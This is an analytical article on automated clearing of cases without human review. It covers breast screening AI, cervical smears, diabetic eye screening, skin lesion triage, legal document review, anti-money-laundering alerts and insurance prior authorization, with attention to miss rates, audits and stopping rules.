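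The body that assessed the product presumably saw more, but The Next Web reports that Vara has not named it. The article's main criticism is that PRAIM tested radiologists who had AI support, while the certificate allows the software to work without a radiologist. It also notes that Vara's documents give different figures for the share of Germany's screening programme that uses its software, from roughly 50% to more than 60%. The article acknowledges that neither point makes the certificate unsound, but both are reasons to ask for the unpublished figures.

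None of the announcements names a programme that has started clearing mammograms with the product. Vara writes that programmes will not adopt it "tomorrow", and AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* reports that availability depends on national guidelines and clinical readiness. Germany's programme, where Vara is most widely used, still does not allow clearing.

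So far, most independent reaction has come from journalists. The medical imaging site RT Medical points out that no peer-reviewed study has evaluated this kind of clearing in live use, and that only years of use will show whether ATMON detects drift in time. In June, before the announcement, the German consumer health magazine Gute Pillen – Schlechte Pillen told readers that AI should support medical experts and not interpret images alone.

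### What a stopping rule must specify

"Return to full reading if performance falls" is not yet a rule that anyone can check. A programme has to say which signal it will watch, what value of that signal will stop the clearing, and how long a fault could continue before the signal reaches that value. It also has to say what happens to the women already cleared. For the invented system in a programme of 100,000 women a year, the rule might look like this:

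| Signal | Limit | Likely delay | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 archived cancers, run before each update | More than 35 cleared | None, since no patient is affected yet | Keep the old version |
| Weekly cleared share at a site with 400 mammograms a week | Below 55% or above 74% | About a week | Return that site to full reading |
| Cancers found in a 5% random audit | Five or more in a year | Up to several years for a doubling | Return all sites to full reading |
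| Registry cancers among one year's cleared women | 50 or more | Two years or longer | Return all sites to full reading and review the threshold |

The numbers are illustrative. The weekly share would almost never fall outside those limits by chance, and the registry count would reach 50 by chance about one year in a hundred. Stricter limits would catch smaller faults but cause more false alarms, each of which sends thousands of mammograms back to radiologists, who may be too few to read them.

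The longer a fault goes undetected, the more harm the rule can cause. A site that screens 400 women a week clears about 260 of them. If the weekly share reveals a fault, a radiologist can read all of that week's cleared mammograms in under three hours. If the registry reveals a fault two years after it began, the programme will have cleared about 129,000 mammograms. Reading them would take 1,400 hours, and some of the cancers on them will already have spread.

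Returning to full reading, as Vara describes, protects women screened after the alarm. The company's announcements do not mention any review of mammograms the software cleared before the alarm. A programme can do such a review only if it stores each mammogram with its score, the software version, the threshold and the machine that took the image. If a software update caused the fault, the programme could run the previous version on everything cleared since the update and have radiologists read the mammograms that version would have sent to them. If a new machine caused it, the previous version may make the same mistake, so radiologists should read all the cleared mammograms from that machine, starting with the highest scores.

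Someone also has to decide when to tell the women and when clearing may resume. The manufacturer should not make these decisions alone, because it loses business whenever a site returns to full reading. If the programme publishes its limits beforehand, outsiders can check whether it followed them.

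## What happened in services that have cleared cases for years

Automated clearing of mammograms is new, but regulators have let machines clear other medical cases without human review since the 1990s. American laboratories gained permission in 1998 to file some cervical smears that no person had examined. Software has cleared patients in Scotland's diabetic eye screening for over a decade, and English guidance has allowed software to rule out skin cancer without a dermatologist since 2025.

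### Cervical smears

For a traditional smear test, a technician searches a slide of cells under a microscope, and most slides are normal. The American company NeoPath built a machine called AutoPap to help read the slides. The FDA first allowed it only to recheck slides that technicians had called negative. NeoPath then asked to have it read slides first and clear those least likely to be abnormal without human review. Citeline's *In Brief* reported that an FDA advisory panel rejected the request in September 1996 and that the company returned with new data on about 31,500 slides.

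The FDA (1998) approved this use on 5 May. AutoPap could mark up to 25% of the slides it processed as needing no further review, but it had to select at least 15%, the riskiest ones, for a second human reading. A laboratory with 100,000 slides could therefore file 25,000 unread, but its technicians would reread about 15,000 of the others. The net saving was about 10,000 readings, or somewhat more if the laboratory already reread some of its negative slides.

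The approval let the system clear up to a quarter of slides without human review but set no limit on the miss rate. An inspector can easily check the share of slides cleared, but those slides would contain more misses if disease became more common.

The study behind AutoPap's FDA approval covered more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories. Oncology News International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* reported that AutoPap reduced both false negatives and false positives compared with standard practice at the time. That result is for the whole screening pathway, including the second readings, so it does not show how many abnormal slides the machine cleared.

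#### The British trial

AutoPap's successor, FocalPoint, kept the clearing function under the name "No Further Review". Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues (2011), in *MAVARIC*, tested it as part of a randomised trial in Manchester. Technicians read samples from women aged 25 to 64 either in the usual way only, or both in the usual way and with a machine that chose which parts of each slide they examined. The researchers counted how many cases of moderate or severe precancer, confirmed by examining tissue, each method found. They assessed the reliability of "No Further Review" separately.

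*MAVARIC* found that the automated method was significantly less sensitive and its cost-effectiveness uncertain, and concluded that introducing it was not justified at the time. Yet according to Zenopa's *Source BioScience technology to be used in NHS cancer screening* (2011), the supplier, Source BioScience, announced in July 2011 that the NHS screening programme had approved "No Further Review" following the trial's recommendations. Laboratories could then report up to a quarter of samples as clear without human examination.

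These two decisions are compatible, because a machine may reliably recognise the easiest quarter of slides and still be poor at pointing a technician to a few abnormal cells on the rest. But the company that sold the system announced the approval, and an approval does not show how many laboratories used it.

By the end of 2019, England had switched to testing samples first for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancers. Technicians now examine cells only when a sample contains the virus. They have far fewer slides to read, and a larger share are abnormal, so clearing the most normal ones saves much less work. This is enough to explain why clearing lost its purpose in England, whatever its miss rate was. In the United States, the FDA has a newer category for AI products that select areas of a smear slide to help a human reader make the diagnosis.

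### Scotland's autograder

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. This damage, diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness, but treatment works best before the patient notices anything wrong. Screening services therefore photograph the eyes of people with diabetes every year or two.

Scotland uses software called iGradingM to sort the photographs. If a patient's images show any retinopathy or are too poor to grade, the software sends them to human graders for up to three levels of review. It clears the rest.

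Philip, Fleming and colleagues (2007), in *The efficacy of automated "disease/no disease" grading for diabetic retinopathy*, tested an early version of the software on 6,722 consecutive patients in one region. Their results suggested that it could cut human grading by more than 45%. Scotland's screening collaborative asked for a test in other centres before using it nationally, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Large-scale audit validates automated screening*. The audit covered 78,601 images from two regional programmes.

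The software missed 31 of 1,130 cases (2.7%) of referable maculopathy, damage near the centre of the retina that needs a specialist's attention. It also missed three of 387 milder cases and three of 1,827 cases with ungradable images. It was expected to reduce human grading by 36.3%, well below the first study's estimate. A service that had hired staff on the basis of that estimate would have had too few graders.

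WHO's *Scotland, United Kingdom* dates the software's introduction to 2012, though other accounts give 2011. It reports that the software clears about 40% of patients, close to what the audit predicted.

#### Misses by severity

The software looks for the earliest signs of retinopathy, but only more advanced disease needs treatment. This makes the threshold safer than if the software looked only for disease that needed treatment. If it misses a patient's first tiny haemorrhage, the patient usually comes to no harm as long as the next screening finds it.

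Fleming, Mellor and colleagues, in *Deep learning detection of diabetic retinopathy in Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme* (2024), show how large the gap can be. They developed a possible replacement for iGradingM and ran it on images from 179,944 patients, taken from 2006 to 2016. It would have cleared 56% of about 950,000 screening visits. Their published counts give the misses among these roughly 534,000 cleared visits:

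| Final grade in the screening programme | Visits | Cleared by the new software | Misses among cleared visits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any retinopathy | 303,154 | 32,762 | 1 in 16 |
| Observable disease, which needs closer watching | 17,201 | 588 | 1 in 910 |
| Referable disease | 22,948 | 348 | 1 in 1,530 |

The NPV is therefore 93.9% for any retinopathy and 99.93% for referable disease. As with chest X-rays, it depends mainly on what counts as a miss.

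The true miss rates are probably higher. From about 2012, no human graded the patients iGradingM had cleared, so the programme's final grade for them was iGradingM's own. If iGradingM and the new software missed the same diseased eye, the study counted the new software as correct.

#### How Scotland checks its grading

Scotland tests its graders on shared sets of images. In two early rounds, in 2008 and 2010, graders assessed the same 100 images and the researchers compared their answers with a consensus (Goatman, Philip and colleagues, 2013). Fleming and colleagues later used 744 images from this quality assurance scheme to compare people with software.

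The UK National Screening Committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026) reports that iGradingM was less sensitive to retinopathy on those images than the human graders. It was also less sensitive when combined with the people who grade the images it passes on, because they don't see the cases it misses. These results exaggerate the danger to ordinary patients, because about 91% of the images showed retinopathy and the scheme had deliberately included difficult ones. Still, the comparison shows that software can stay in use for years even though trained people would find more disease.

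### England's longer wait

Scottish results do not transfer directly to England. Scotland takes one photograph of each eye and widens the pupil only when necessary, while England takes two and always widens it. In England, a person grades every set of images, and a second person checks all the sets graded abnormal and a random 10% of those graded normal. Most normal results therefore depend on one human reader, and if software replaced that reader, no person would review them.

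*Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (Zhelev, Peters and colleagues, 2021), a review for the national committee, found the software promising but the evidence insufficient. Results depended heavily on where researchers had tested a product, and there were no good comparisons of patient outcomes.

#### Eight systems on the same patients

Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues ran the largest test since then, reported in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025). They invited 25 companies to submit software, and eight accepted. Each system analysed the same images from 201,438 screening visits at a north-east London service in 2021 and 2022. The companies could not see the human grades and had not trained their systems on these images.

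The results for four of the systems show again why NPV is a poor way to rank them. The counts of missed cases follow from the published sensitivities:

| System | Share of visits cleared | Referable cases cleared, of 24,479 | NPV | Proliferative cases cleared, of 1,978 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| EyeArt | 52% | about 440 | 99.6% | about 12 |
| NEC | 27% | about 320 | 99.4% | about 10 |
| DRISTi | 50% | about 3,130 | 96.8% | about 26 |
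| MONA | 77% | about 3,870 | 97.5% | about 63 |

EyeArt missed more referable cases than NEC but had a higher NPV, because it also cleared many more healthy people, making its misses a smaller share of everyone it cleared. The same was true of MONA compared with DRISTi.

Proliferative retinopathy, in the last column, is the most advanced stage, when fragile new vessels grow and may bleed. The systems detected 95.8% to 99.5% of these cases. In a longer series from two London services, human graders making the first assessment correctly marked 96.4% of active proliferative cases for referral, so the best systems compare well with people at this stage.

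The milder misses did less harm. In 18,887 visits by patients with referable disease and good eyesight, each system cleared between five and 24 patients whom the service had referred urgently to an eye specialist. The service kept most of the other missed patients under review, photographing them again after one, three or six months. Referring everyone with poor eyesight to a human grader, whatever the software found, would also catch some of the misses. With that rule, the lowest sensitivity for referable disease rose from about 84% to 87%.

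All these figures use the final human grade as the truth, so they leave out most cases that both the first grader and the software missed.

#### Results by ethnic group

The London service has enough White, Black and South Asian patients to compare the three groups. For severe disease, a system's sensitivity usually varied by less than two percentage points between them. Rudnicka and colleagues describe the performance as equitable. For all referable disease, that description fits some products much better than others:

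| Sensitivity for referable disease | White | Black | South Asian |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| EyeArt | 97.8% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| NEC | 99.1% | 98.2% | 98.6% |
| DRISTi | 91.0% | 83.9% | 86.4% |
| Retmarker | 87.6% | 80.3% | 82.8% |

DRISTi cleared 16% of Black patients with referable disease, compared with 9% of White patients. It also raised fewer false alarms for Black patients (38% versus 54%), so it may give them lower scores overall. A single threshold would then protect Black patients less. Most of the extra misses were mild, but a service could avoid them by choosing a different product.

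#### The national decision

Human graders in England must detect more than 85% of referable disease. DRISTi's overall rate of 87.2% would meet that standard, but the 2026 review judged software by whether it matched human graders in the same study. Only EyeArt, NEC and EyeCheckup did so for referable disease. These three would clear between 27% and 52% of visits, compared with 77% for MONA.

The review concluded that some systems were accurate enough to try in the working service. It also found too little evidence about effects on patients, and no evidence on cost that met its criteria. An older English estimate put the saving from clearing cases at £8 million to £10 million a year for about two million people screened, or £4 to £5 each.

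The UK National Screening Committee does not currently recommend automated grading anywhere in the UK, although Scotland uses it. It consulted on the new evidence from May to 3 August 2026 (*UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). English services still use human graders while they wait for an updated recommendation.

Under the proposal, a person would still grade a random 10% of the images the software cleared, and the review suggests a larger share at first. This check would work much better than the same one in breast screening, because referable eye disease is far more common than breast cancer. EyeArt missed about one referable case in every 240 visits it cleared. A service the size of the London one, with 100,000 visits a year, would find about 22 such misses a year in a 10% sample, provided its graders recognised them. It could reliably detect a doubling in misses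 in about five months, whereas the hypothetical breast screening system would need to screen 260,000 women to do the same. For proliferative disease, the most severe form, the London sample would contain less than one miss a year, so the audit would be slow to reveal a fault that affected only those cases.

### Skin lesions

In England, family doctors send people with suspicious moles or other marks to an urgent skin cancer service. DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, analyses photographs of these lesions. It is certified in Europe as Class III, the highest-risk class and one above that of Vara's mammography software. The company says in *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* that this certification authorises the software to make decisions about skin cancer without oversight.

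The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and devices, published *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* on 1 May 2025. It conditionally recommended DERM for three years while the NHS gathers more evidence on accuracy and cost, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. A NICE committee will then reconsider DERM.

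The guidance allows DERM to work alone for some patients, but those with brown or black skin (Fitzpatrick types V and VI) should also have a dermatologist's review, as the company's founder explains in Daly, *NICE recommends DERM for early use within the NHS*. This protects them from relying on software alone, but they gain less from any shorter waits. The London eye study could compare ethnic groups because it included about 34,000 visits by Black patients.

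#### What an NPV of 99.8% means here

Philpott (2024), in *NHS report touts effectiveness of Skin Analytics' DERM AI melanoma tool*, describes an NHS report on more than 33,500 patients. In that report, DERM had an NPV of 99.8%, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists who saw patients in person. Skin Analytics cites the same figures for melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer. At those rates, one in 500 negative results from DERM would be a missed melanoma, compared with one in 91 from dermatologists.

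The comparison between DERM and the dermatologists is fair only if their patients had the same risk of melanoma. DERM appears more than five times as safe, but two equally good tests would produce this difference if melanoma was about five and a half times as common among the dermatologists' patients.

The NPV for melanoma also leaves out other skin cancers. According to company figures reported by Health Tech Digital, DERM detects 97% of cancers, and services using it have seen more than 165,000 patients and identified over 15,500 skin cancers, a prevalence of about 9%. At those rates, the software would miss about 280 cancers in every 100,000 patients. If it cleared 40% of patients (an assumption), about one in 140 cleared patients would have some form of skin cancer. Many of these cancers would probably be slow-growing, so this rate is less alarming than the same rate would be for melanoma.

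#### After the software says no

Britain has no skin cancer screening programme, so a patient whom DERM discharges has no scheduled second check. If DERM missed a cancer, she has to notice that the mole has changed and return to her doctor. The company or hospital can count the miss only if someone then connects the new diagnosis with the earlier discharge. The reported 97% therefore depends on how completely and for how long someone follows the discharged patients.

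Clearing cases could help people waiting outside the urgent service. In NICE's *Consultation comments and responses*, one respondent claimed that a third of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas (another potentially dangerous skin cancer) are in patients on non-urgent routes, and that the delays affect older, Black and Asian patients most. NICE's committee accepted that there was an unmet need. If dermatologists spend the saved time on patients on non-urgent routes, clearing could lead to earlier diagnoses overall. The three-year evaluation could show this only if it included those patients.

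### When another screening can repair a miss

Repeat screening helps only if the next test finds what the last one missed. Suppose software wrongly clears 2% of people with referable eye disease. If its second result were independent of the first, it would miss only one in 2,500 of them twice. But the same software examines the same eye each time, so its errors may repeat. If half the misses were in eyes it could never read correctly, it would still miss about one in 100 people with the disease after two screenings.

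Retinopathy often becomes easier to see as it gets worse. All eight systems in the London study detected a larger share of proliferative cases than of mild retinopathy with maculopathy. DRISTi missed 16% of the milder cases and 1.3% of the proliferative ones. Software that misses early damage therefore has a good chance of detecting it at a later screening, although some patients may still lose part of their sight because of the delay.

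England invites people every two years instead of every year once they have had two consecutive results without referable disease, so someone whom software wrongly clears twice will wait longer for the next check. That check also depends on the patient attending, and only 67.9% of those invited in England did so in 2020/21, during the pandemic.

| | Cervical smears | Diabetic eye disease | Skin lesions |
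|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Low in routine screening | Referable disease at 12% of London visits | Skin cancer in about 9% of patients |
| Usual speed of harm | Years | Months to years | Months for an aggressive melanoma |
| Next look after clearing | Three to five years in England at the time of the trial | One or two years | Only if the patient returns |
| Main check on misses | Trials before approval | Large audit before national use, then shared test images | Company monitoring and a three-year NHS evaluation |
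| Use today | Little purpose in England since HPV testing | Routine in Scotland, not recommended in England | Conditional in England |

Of these services, only Scotland's has a long, continuous record. It screened often for a slow-moving disease, set its threshold well below the point of treatment, and ran a large local test before automated clearing began. One example cannot show which of these mattered. Cervical screening also involved a slow-moving disease and repeat tests, but automated clearing became less useful there when the test changed. England screens for the same eye disease as Scotland but has not adopted automated clearing, largely because its advisers want evidence on patients and costs as well as accuracy.

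Mammography also has regular repeat screening, but it protects patients less because some cancers are diagnosed between screens (interval cancers). Skin lesions have no scheduled repeat check, so DERM needs a lower miss rate for dangerous cancers than Scotland's software needs for early retinopathy.

Long use is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The 2026 review of research published since 2020 found no study that measured whether automated grading changed how many patients lost their sight.

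## Whether the reasoning carries over to documents, payments and insurance claims

In breast screening, a biopsy can usually settle whether a woman had cancer, but lawyers searching for relevant documents have no equivalent test. Tumours don't adapt to screening software, whereas the criminals banks look for change their behaviour to avoid notice. A cancer the software misses harms the patient, but in health insurance, software that clears a request approves it, so the greater risk to patients comes from the requests it doesn't clear.

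### Documents that no lawyer reads

In an American lawsuit, each side has to hand over the documents that the other side is entitled to see. A company may have a million emails, too many to read, so its lawyers use search terms or software trained on examples to pick out the ones likely to be relevant. They presume the rest, called the *null set*, is irrelevant and don't read it.

*Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown*, by the law firm Hunton, defines an *elusion test* as a random audit of the null set, and the elusion rate as the share of the sample that turns out to be relevant. The elusion rate is the same measure as the miss rate among cleared cases.

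Suppose a search of a million documents discards 900,000, and 1% of those are relevant. The NPV is 99%, and 9,000 relevant documents remain unseen. To judge whether that is a lot, the lawyers also need to know how many they found. They can then calculate sensitivity, which they call *recall*:

recall = relevant documents found / (relevant documents found + elusion rate × documents discarded)

| Relevant documents found | Relevant documents discarded | Recall |
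|---:|---:|---:|
| 36,000 | 9,000 | 80% |
| 9,000 | 9,000 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |

In the last row, the search did no better than chance. Only 1% of the million documents were relevant, so lawyers who picked 100,000 at random would have found about as many relevant ones. The elusion rate is the same in all three rows, so it doesn't distinguish this search from the other two.

#### How large a sample

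Lawyers often choose a sample that gives 95% confidence and a margin of error of 2 percentage points, which means reading about 2,400 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in the field on one version of this number, 2,399. The margin is calculated for the worst case, when half the documents are relevant. If the true rate is near 1%, a margin of 2 points is twice the rate.

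An exact calculation gives a better interval. If 24 of the 2,400 sampled documents are relevant, the 95% confidence interval is 0.64% to 1.5%, or 5,800 to 13,400 missed documents. If the lawyers found 36,000 relevant documents, recall is between 73% and 86%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) complains that sellers and commentators have greatly exaggerated how precisely such samples can measure recall. JD Supra's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample* criticises practitioners who choose a margin of error of 5 percentage points whatever their data look like. That margin requires only about 385 documents, of which about four would be relevant at a rate of 1%.

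A better method starts from the recall the lawyers want. The required sample then depends on how many relevant documents they found, how many documents they discarded and what elusion rate they expect, according to *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists. Lawyers who found 1,000 relevant documents and want a recall of at least 75% can leave no more than 333 among the 900,000 they discarded, or 1 in 2,700. Finding no relevant documents in a sample of 2,400 would not show this, because the true rate could still be 1 in 800, which would make recall only 47%. They would need to read about 8,100 without finding a relevant one. Lawyers who found 36,000 relevant documents could miss 12,000 and still meet the target.

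#### What courts accept

Courts have ordered elusion tests even where lawyers used ordinary search terms instead of trained software. e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* reports one such case, in which Judge Johnston told the defendants to sample their null set with a margin of error of 2 percentage points. He disagreed with their objection that this would be costly. At an assumed 50 documents an hour, a lawyer would need 48 hours to read the sample of 2,400 documents and 18,000 hours to read a null set of 900,000.

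A later dispute, *Deal Genius v. O2COOL* (2023), shows that the errors a sample can reveal depend on which documents the null set includes. According to the decision published by FindLaw, the court ordered Deal Genius to repeat part of its search and then sample the documents that matched none of four search queries. The law firm Sidley describes a wider null set, which also includes documents that matched but that the company's lawyers read and judged irrelevant. Sampling this wider set can reveal the lawyers' mistakes as well as gaps in the search terms.

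Neither case sets a minimum standard for other courts to apply. Grossman and Cormack wrote in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools* (January 2021) that no organisation had set standards for these tools, and that lawyers still disagreed about what counted as a reasonable process or an acceptable result. Consilio's *Sampling Techniques for Litigation and Investigations* (2022) quotes a 2008 federal court ruling that a party must be ready to explain its method and show that it carried it out properly.

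This vagueness is partly sensible, because the 9,000 missed documents could all be unimportant or could include the email that decides the case. The lawyers, reading 50 documents an hour, would need two hours to find each missed one. A judge can reasonably consider that effort worthwhile in a dispute over a fatal accident but excessive in one over a small unpaid bill.

#### Relevance is an opinion

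The reference standard in document review is another lawyer's judgement. If a second lawyer agreed with the first on only 12 of the 24 documents marked relevant in the sample, the elusion rate would halve and recall would rise from 80% to 89%, even though the review had found no more relevant documents. The person who reads the sample also usually works for the side that would prefer not to hand documents over. Hiding which documents came from the null set would help, as it did when a radiologist graded missed X-rays without knowing who had missed them.

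Wrongly rejecting relevant documents in the main review also lowers recall. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the null set can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that lawyers have read. In the first row of the table, the lawyers read 100,000 documents and rejected 64,000. If a tenth of those rejections were wrong, another 6,400 relevant documents are missing, and recall falls from 80% to 70%.

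Litigation has one large advantage over medicine because a sampled document can be judged at once. If the sample contains relevant documents that the search missed, the lawyers can add search terms and search again before the trial.

### Alerts that a bank's software closes

Banks must report transactions that may involve money laundering. They check payments against a set of rules, and analysts investigate the resulting alerts. Nobody examines the payments that match no rule, so banks have long cleared most payments automatically. The newer step is to have a model score the alerts and close the lowest-scoring ones before an analyst sees them.

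About 95% to 98% of money-laundering alerts are false, according to *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021). If 5% are worth reporting, closing alerts at random would give an NPV of 95%. In tests on real bank data, the paper's model could remove 80% of the false alerts while keeping over 90% of the true ones. For every 10,000 alerts, it would close 7,600 harmless ones and up to 50 that an analyst would have reported. The NPV would be at least 99.3%, but the bank could miss up to a tenth of the alerts worth reporting.

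The review *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) reports that a model Jullum and colleagues tested at the Norwegian bank DNB cut manual reviews by 51% and detected 80% of suspicious cases. If both figures describe the same setting, the model saved less work than the first model and missed twice the share of suspicious cases. The two banks' data differ, so the comparison doesn't show which model is better.

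Gerlings and Constantiou (2022), in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring*, followed a European bank that was testing automatic closing only on alerts from its simpler rules. Closing the lowest-scoring alerts cut investigators' work by about 20%, and a separate team evaluated the closed alerts. One investigator still worried about having to reopen alerts the model had closed if they turned up in a later case.

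All these error rates measure agreement with analysts. Gerlings and Constantiou note that banks rarely learn what happened to the cases they reported, and that police investigate only about one report in ten. A "miss" here is an alert that an analyst would have reported, whether or not it involved money laundering. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) points out that banks also keep their data confidential, so outside researchers can seldom repeat a test.

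#### What regulators allow

From July 2027, Article 76 of the European Union's new anti-money laundering regulation will require meaningful human intervention when a bank uses an automated system to accept or refuse a customer, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, or to change how closely it checks someone (Springlex, 2024). The article does not list closing an alert. Like Article 22 of the GDPR, it mainly protects the person the bank is making a decision about, and a customer has no reason to object when the bank closes an alert about them.

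Dutch banks already divide transaction monitoring between models and staff. *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, a white paper the Dutch Banking Association published in August 2026, describes models that close alerts below a probability threshold, with staff checking some of the closed alerts at random. Analysts still decide whether to report a customer to the authorities.

The association accepts that such models will miss some suspicious behaviour, and wants each bank to decide in advance how much it will tolerate. It calls a "no SAR left behind" standard (a SAR is a suspicious activity report) unrealistic, and would judge a new system by whether it is better overall than the old rules, which is again a comparison of whole pathways. It also advises banks to check that no single type of crime makes up too many of the misses. These are sensible tests, but banks save money by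 closing more alerts, while the victims of the crimes bear much of the harm. A bank may therefore tolerate more misses than the public would.

Supervisors can correct this only if they check for it. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Automating Financial Crime Compliance* reports that the Dutch central bank fined the online bank bunq €2.6 million in August 2025, partly for weak follow-up of alerts. The failings dated from 2021 and 2022, and bunq has reportedly objected to the fine.

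In the United States, a bank asked its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, about automating some investigations. Treliant's *Greenlighting Bank's AML Automation Proposal, OCC Slowly Advances Innovation* says the bank planned to keep people on the more complicated alerts and on customers it had reported before, and to check by hand a sample of the software's decisions, including decisions not to report. The regulator replied that software could write the reports as long as they contained everything the rules require.

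### When the cases respond to the rule

Tumours don't change in response to which mammograms a radiologist will read, but money launderers do change their methods to avoid detection, as the Dutch banks note. Their activity can therefore drift towards whatever the software clears.

Take the 10,000 alerts again, with 500 worth reporting. In the first year, the model sends 450 of them to analysts and closes 50. Suppose that by the second year, a quarter of the 450 have come to resemble the alerts it closes:

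| | First year | Second year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reportable alerts sent to analysts | 450 | 338 |
| Reportable alerts closed | 50 | 162 |
| Harmless alerts closed | 7,600 | 7,600 |
| Closed alerts per miss | 153 | 48 |
| NPV | 99.3% | 97.9% |

The software and the amount of crime haven't changed, but the number of misses has more than tripled. The bank sees only that analysts are reporting fewer customers, which a manager could mistake for a fall in crime. An NPV from the first year is therefore weak evidence about the second.

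Retraining may not solve this, because the training data will contain few examples of the new behaviour even if the bank excludes unread alerts, as a screening programme should.

The statistical guarantees for choosing a threshold don't help much here either, because the threshold gives people a reason to make later cases different from the ones used for calibration. A guarantee could hold when the bank switches the model on and fail a few months later.

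Random audits work better, because nobody can predict which closed alerts an analyst will read. An audit of 5% of the closed alerts would contain about 2.5 misses in the first year and about eight in the second. If the auditors recognised every miss, a bank that investigated whenever they found six or more would have an 82% chance of noticing the change and a 4% chance of a false alarm. A few hundred audited alerts are enough because misses are much more common here than in breast screening.

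The Dutch banks point out two weaknesses in such audits. Analysts are scarce, so the samples tend to be small. Analysts also often review sampled cases more quickly than real ones, for example without contacting the customer, and may miss something a full investigation would find. Banks can't sample only the alerts just below the threshold, because offenders may have moved to the lowest scores.

A screening programme can publish its clearing threshold and stopping rule, but a bank that did so would help the people it is trying to catch adapt their behaviour to avoid detection. The new EU regulation limits what banks must tell individuals, and a Dutch court has already held, in another case involving bunq, that the fight against money laundering can outweigh a customer's request for a detailed explanation of a model. Supervisors therefore have to check these systems, because the public lacks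 the information to do so.

Banks can find their missed cases more easily in card fraud than in money laundering. When a bank clears a fraudulent card payment, the cardholder usually notices and complains within weeks, so the bank learns about many of its misses. Money laundering produces no such complaint, because the customer who made the payment wanted it to go through.

### Insurance requests: approving is easier than refusing

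Many American health insurers require *prior authorization*, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before giving certain treatments. Of 93 insurers that answered a survey by state regulators, 84% used AI or machine learning for tasks including prior authorization, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026).

In health insurance, the software looks for treatment requests that the insurer should refuse, and clearing a request means approving it. A miss makes the insurer pay for treatment the patient didn't need, while a false alarm may lead a reviewer to refuse treatment the patient did need. The false alarm is therefore the worse error, unlike in breast screening, where a miss is worse.

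Suppose a treatment costs $1,000 and a review costs $50. Reviewers catch 80% of unjustified requests and wrongly refuse 2% of justified ones. If each wrong refusal does harm worth $5,000 more than the money it saves, then under the clearing rule from the second view, software should approve any request with less than a 1 in 6 chance of being unjustified, without human review.

If an insurer counted only its own money, a wrong refusal would save it $1,000, so review would pay for itself whenever the chance that a request is unjustified exceeded about 1 in 26. The insurer would review far too many requests and have little reason to worry about wrong refusals.

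Lawmakers can leave automated approval mostly alone because an insurer that approves too many claims loses its own money and has reason to stop, whereas it can profit from wrongly refusing them. Wrong approvals can still harm members, who pay for unnecessary treatment through their premiums. An unnecessary operation can also injure the patient, although her doctor has at least judged that she needs it.

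#### The laws on denial

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, follows this reasoning. Since January 2025, it has required a doctor or other qualified clinician to review any denial, delay or modification of care based on medical necessity, according to Cohen Healthcare Law Group's *California’s “Physicians Make Decisions Act” Regulates the Use of AI*. A sponsor of Colorado's 2026 law said that AI may speed up approvals but "cannot be used exclusively to deny coverage", according to EIN Presswire's *Polis Signs Bill to Strengthen AI Guardrails in Healthcare*.

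By April 2026, nine states had laws specifically about AI in coverage decisions, according to KFF's count as reported by Digital Health Insights, and others have followed. They differ in how much they ask of the human reviewer, as summaries in American Medical Association's *State legislative update* and National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) show:

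| Law | Rule for refusals | Date |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | A clinician reviews any denial, delay or modification | In force January 2025 |
| Texas SB 815 | Automated systems may not make the decision, "wholly or partly" | Enacted 2025 |
| Iowa HF 2635 | AI may do the first review but not be the sole basis for a denial | In force July 2026 |
| Georgia SB 444 | A clinician takes part in the review, and AI may not override her | In force January 2027 |
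| Utah SB 319 | The person who refuses must use independent medical judgement | In force January 2027 |

A rule that AI may not be the "sole basis" for a refusal is the easiest to satisfy on paper, because a clinician could approve hundreds of the software's refusals an hour. Automation bias would also make her likely to agree with most of them. Utah's wording is better because it requires her own judgement, but an inspector would still need to know how long she spent on each case.

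A bill that Oklahoma considered this year would have removed the asymmetry between denials and approvals. It required a qualified person to review every determination, including approvals, according to Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight Of Artificial Intelligence In Health Insurance Decisions*. Reviewing approvals would protect insurers from overpaying, though they can protect themselves, and would make patients wait longer for approvals that software could give immediately.

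#### Gaps and disputes

Most workers insured through an employer are in plans that the employer funds itself. Federal law exempts these plans from most state insurance rules, so KFF expects that the state laws on AI would probably not protect their members. Almost all the state laws also cover only decisions about medical necessity, so an insurer may still be able to refuse a claim automatically when the policy excludes the treatment.

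Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance for older people, require a health professional to review refusals based on medical necessity. In traditional Medicare, the government is testing AI for some prior authorizations in six states.

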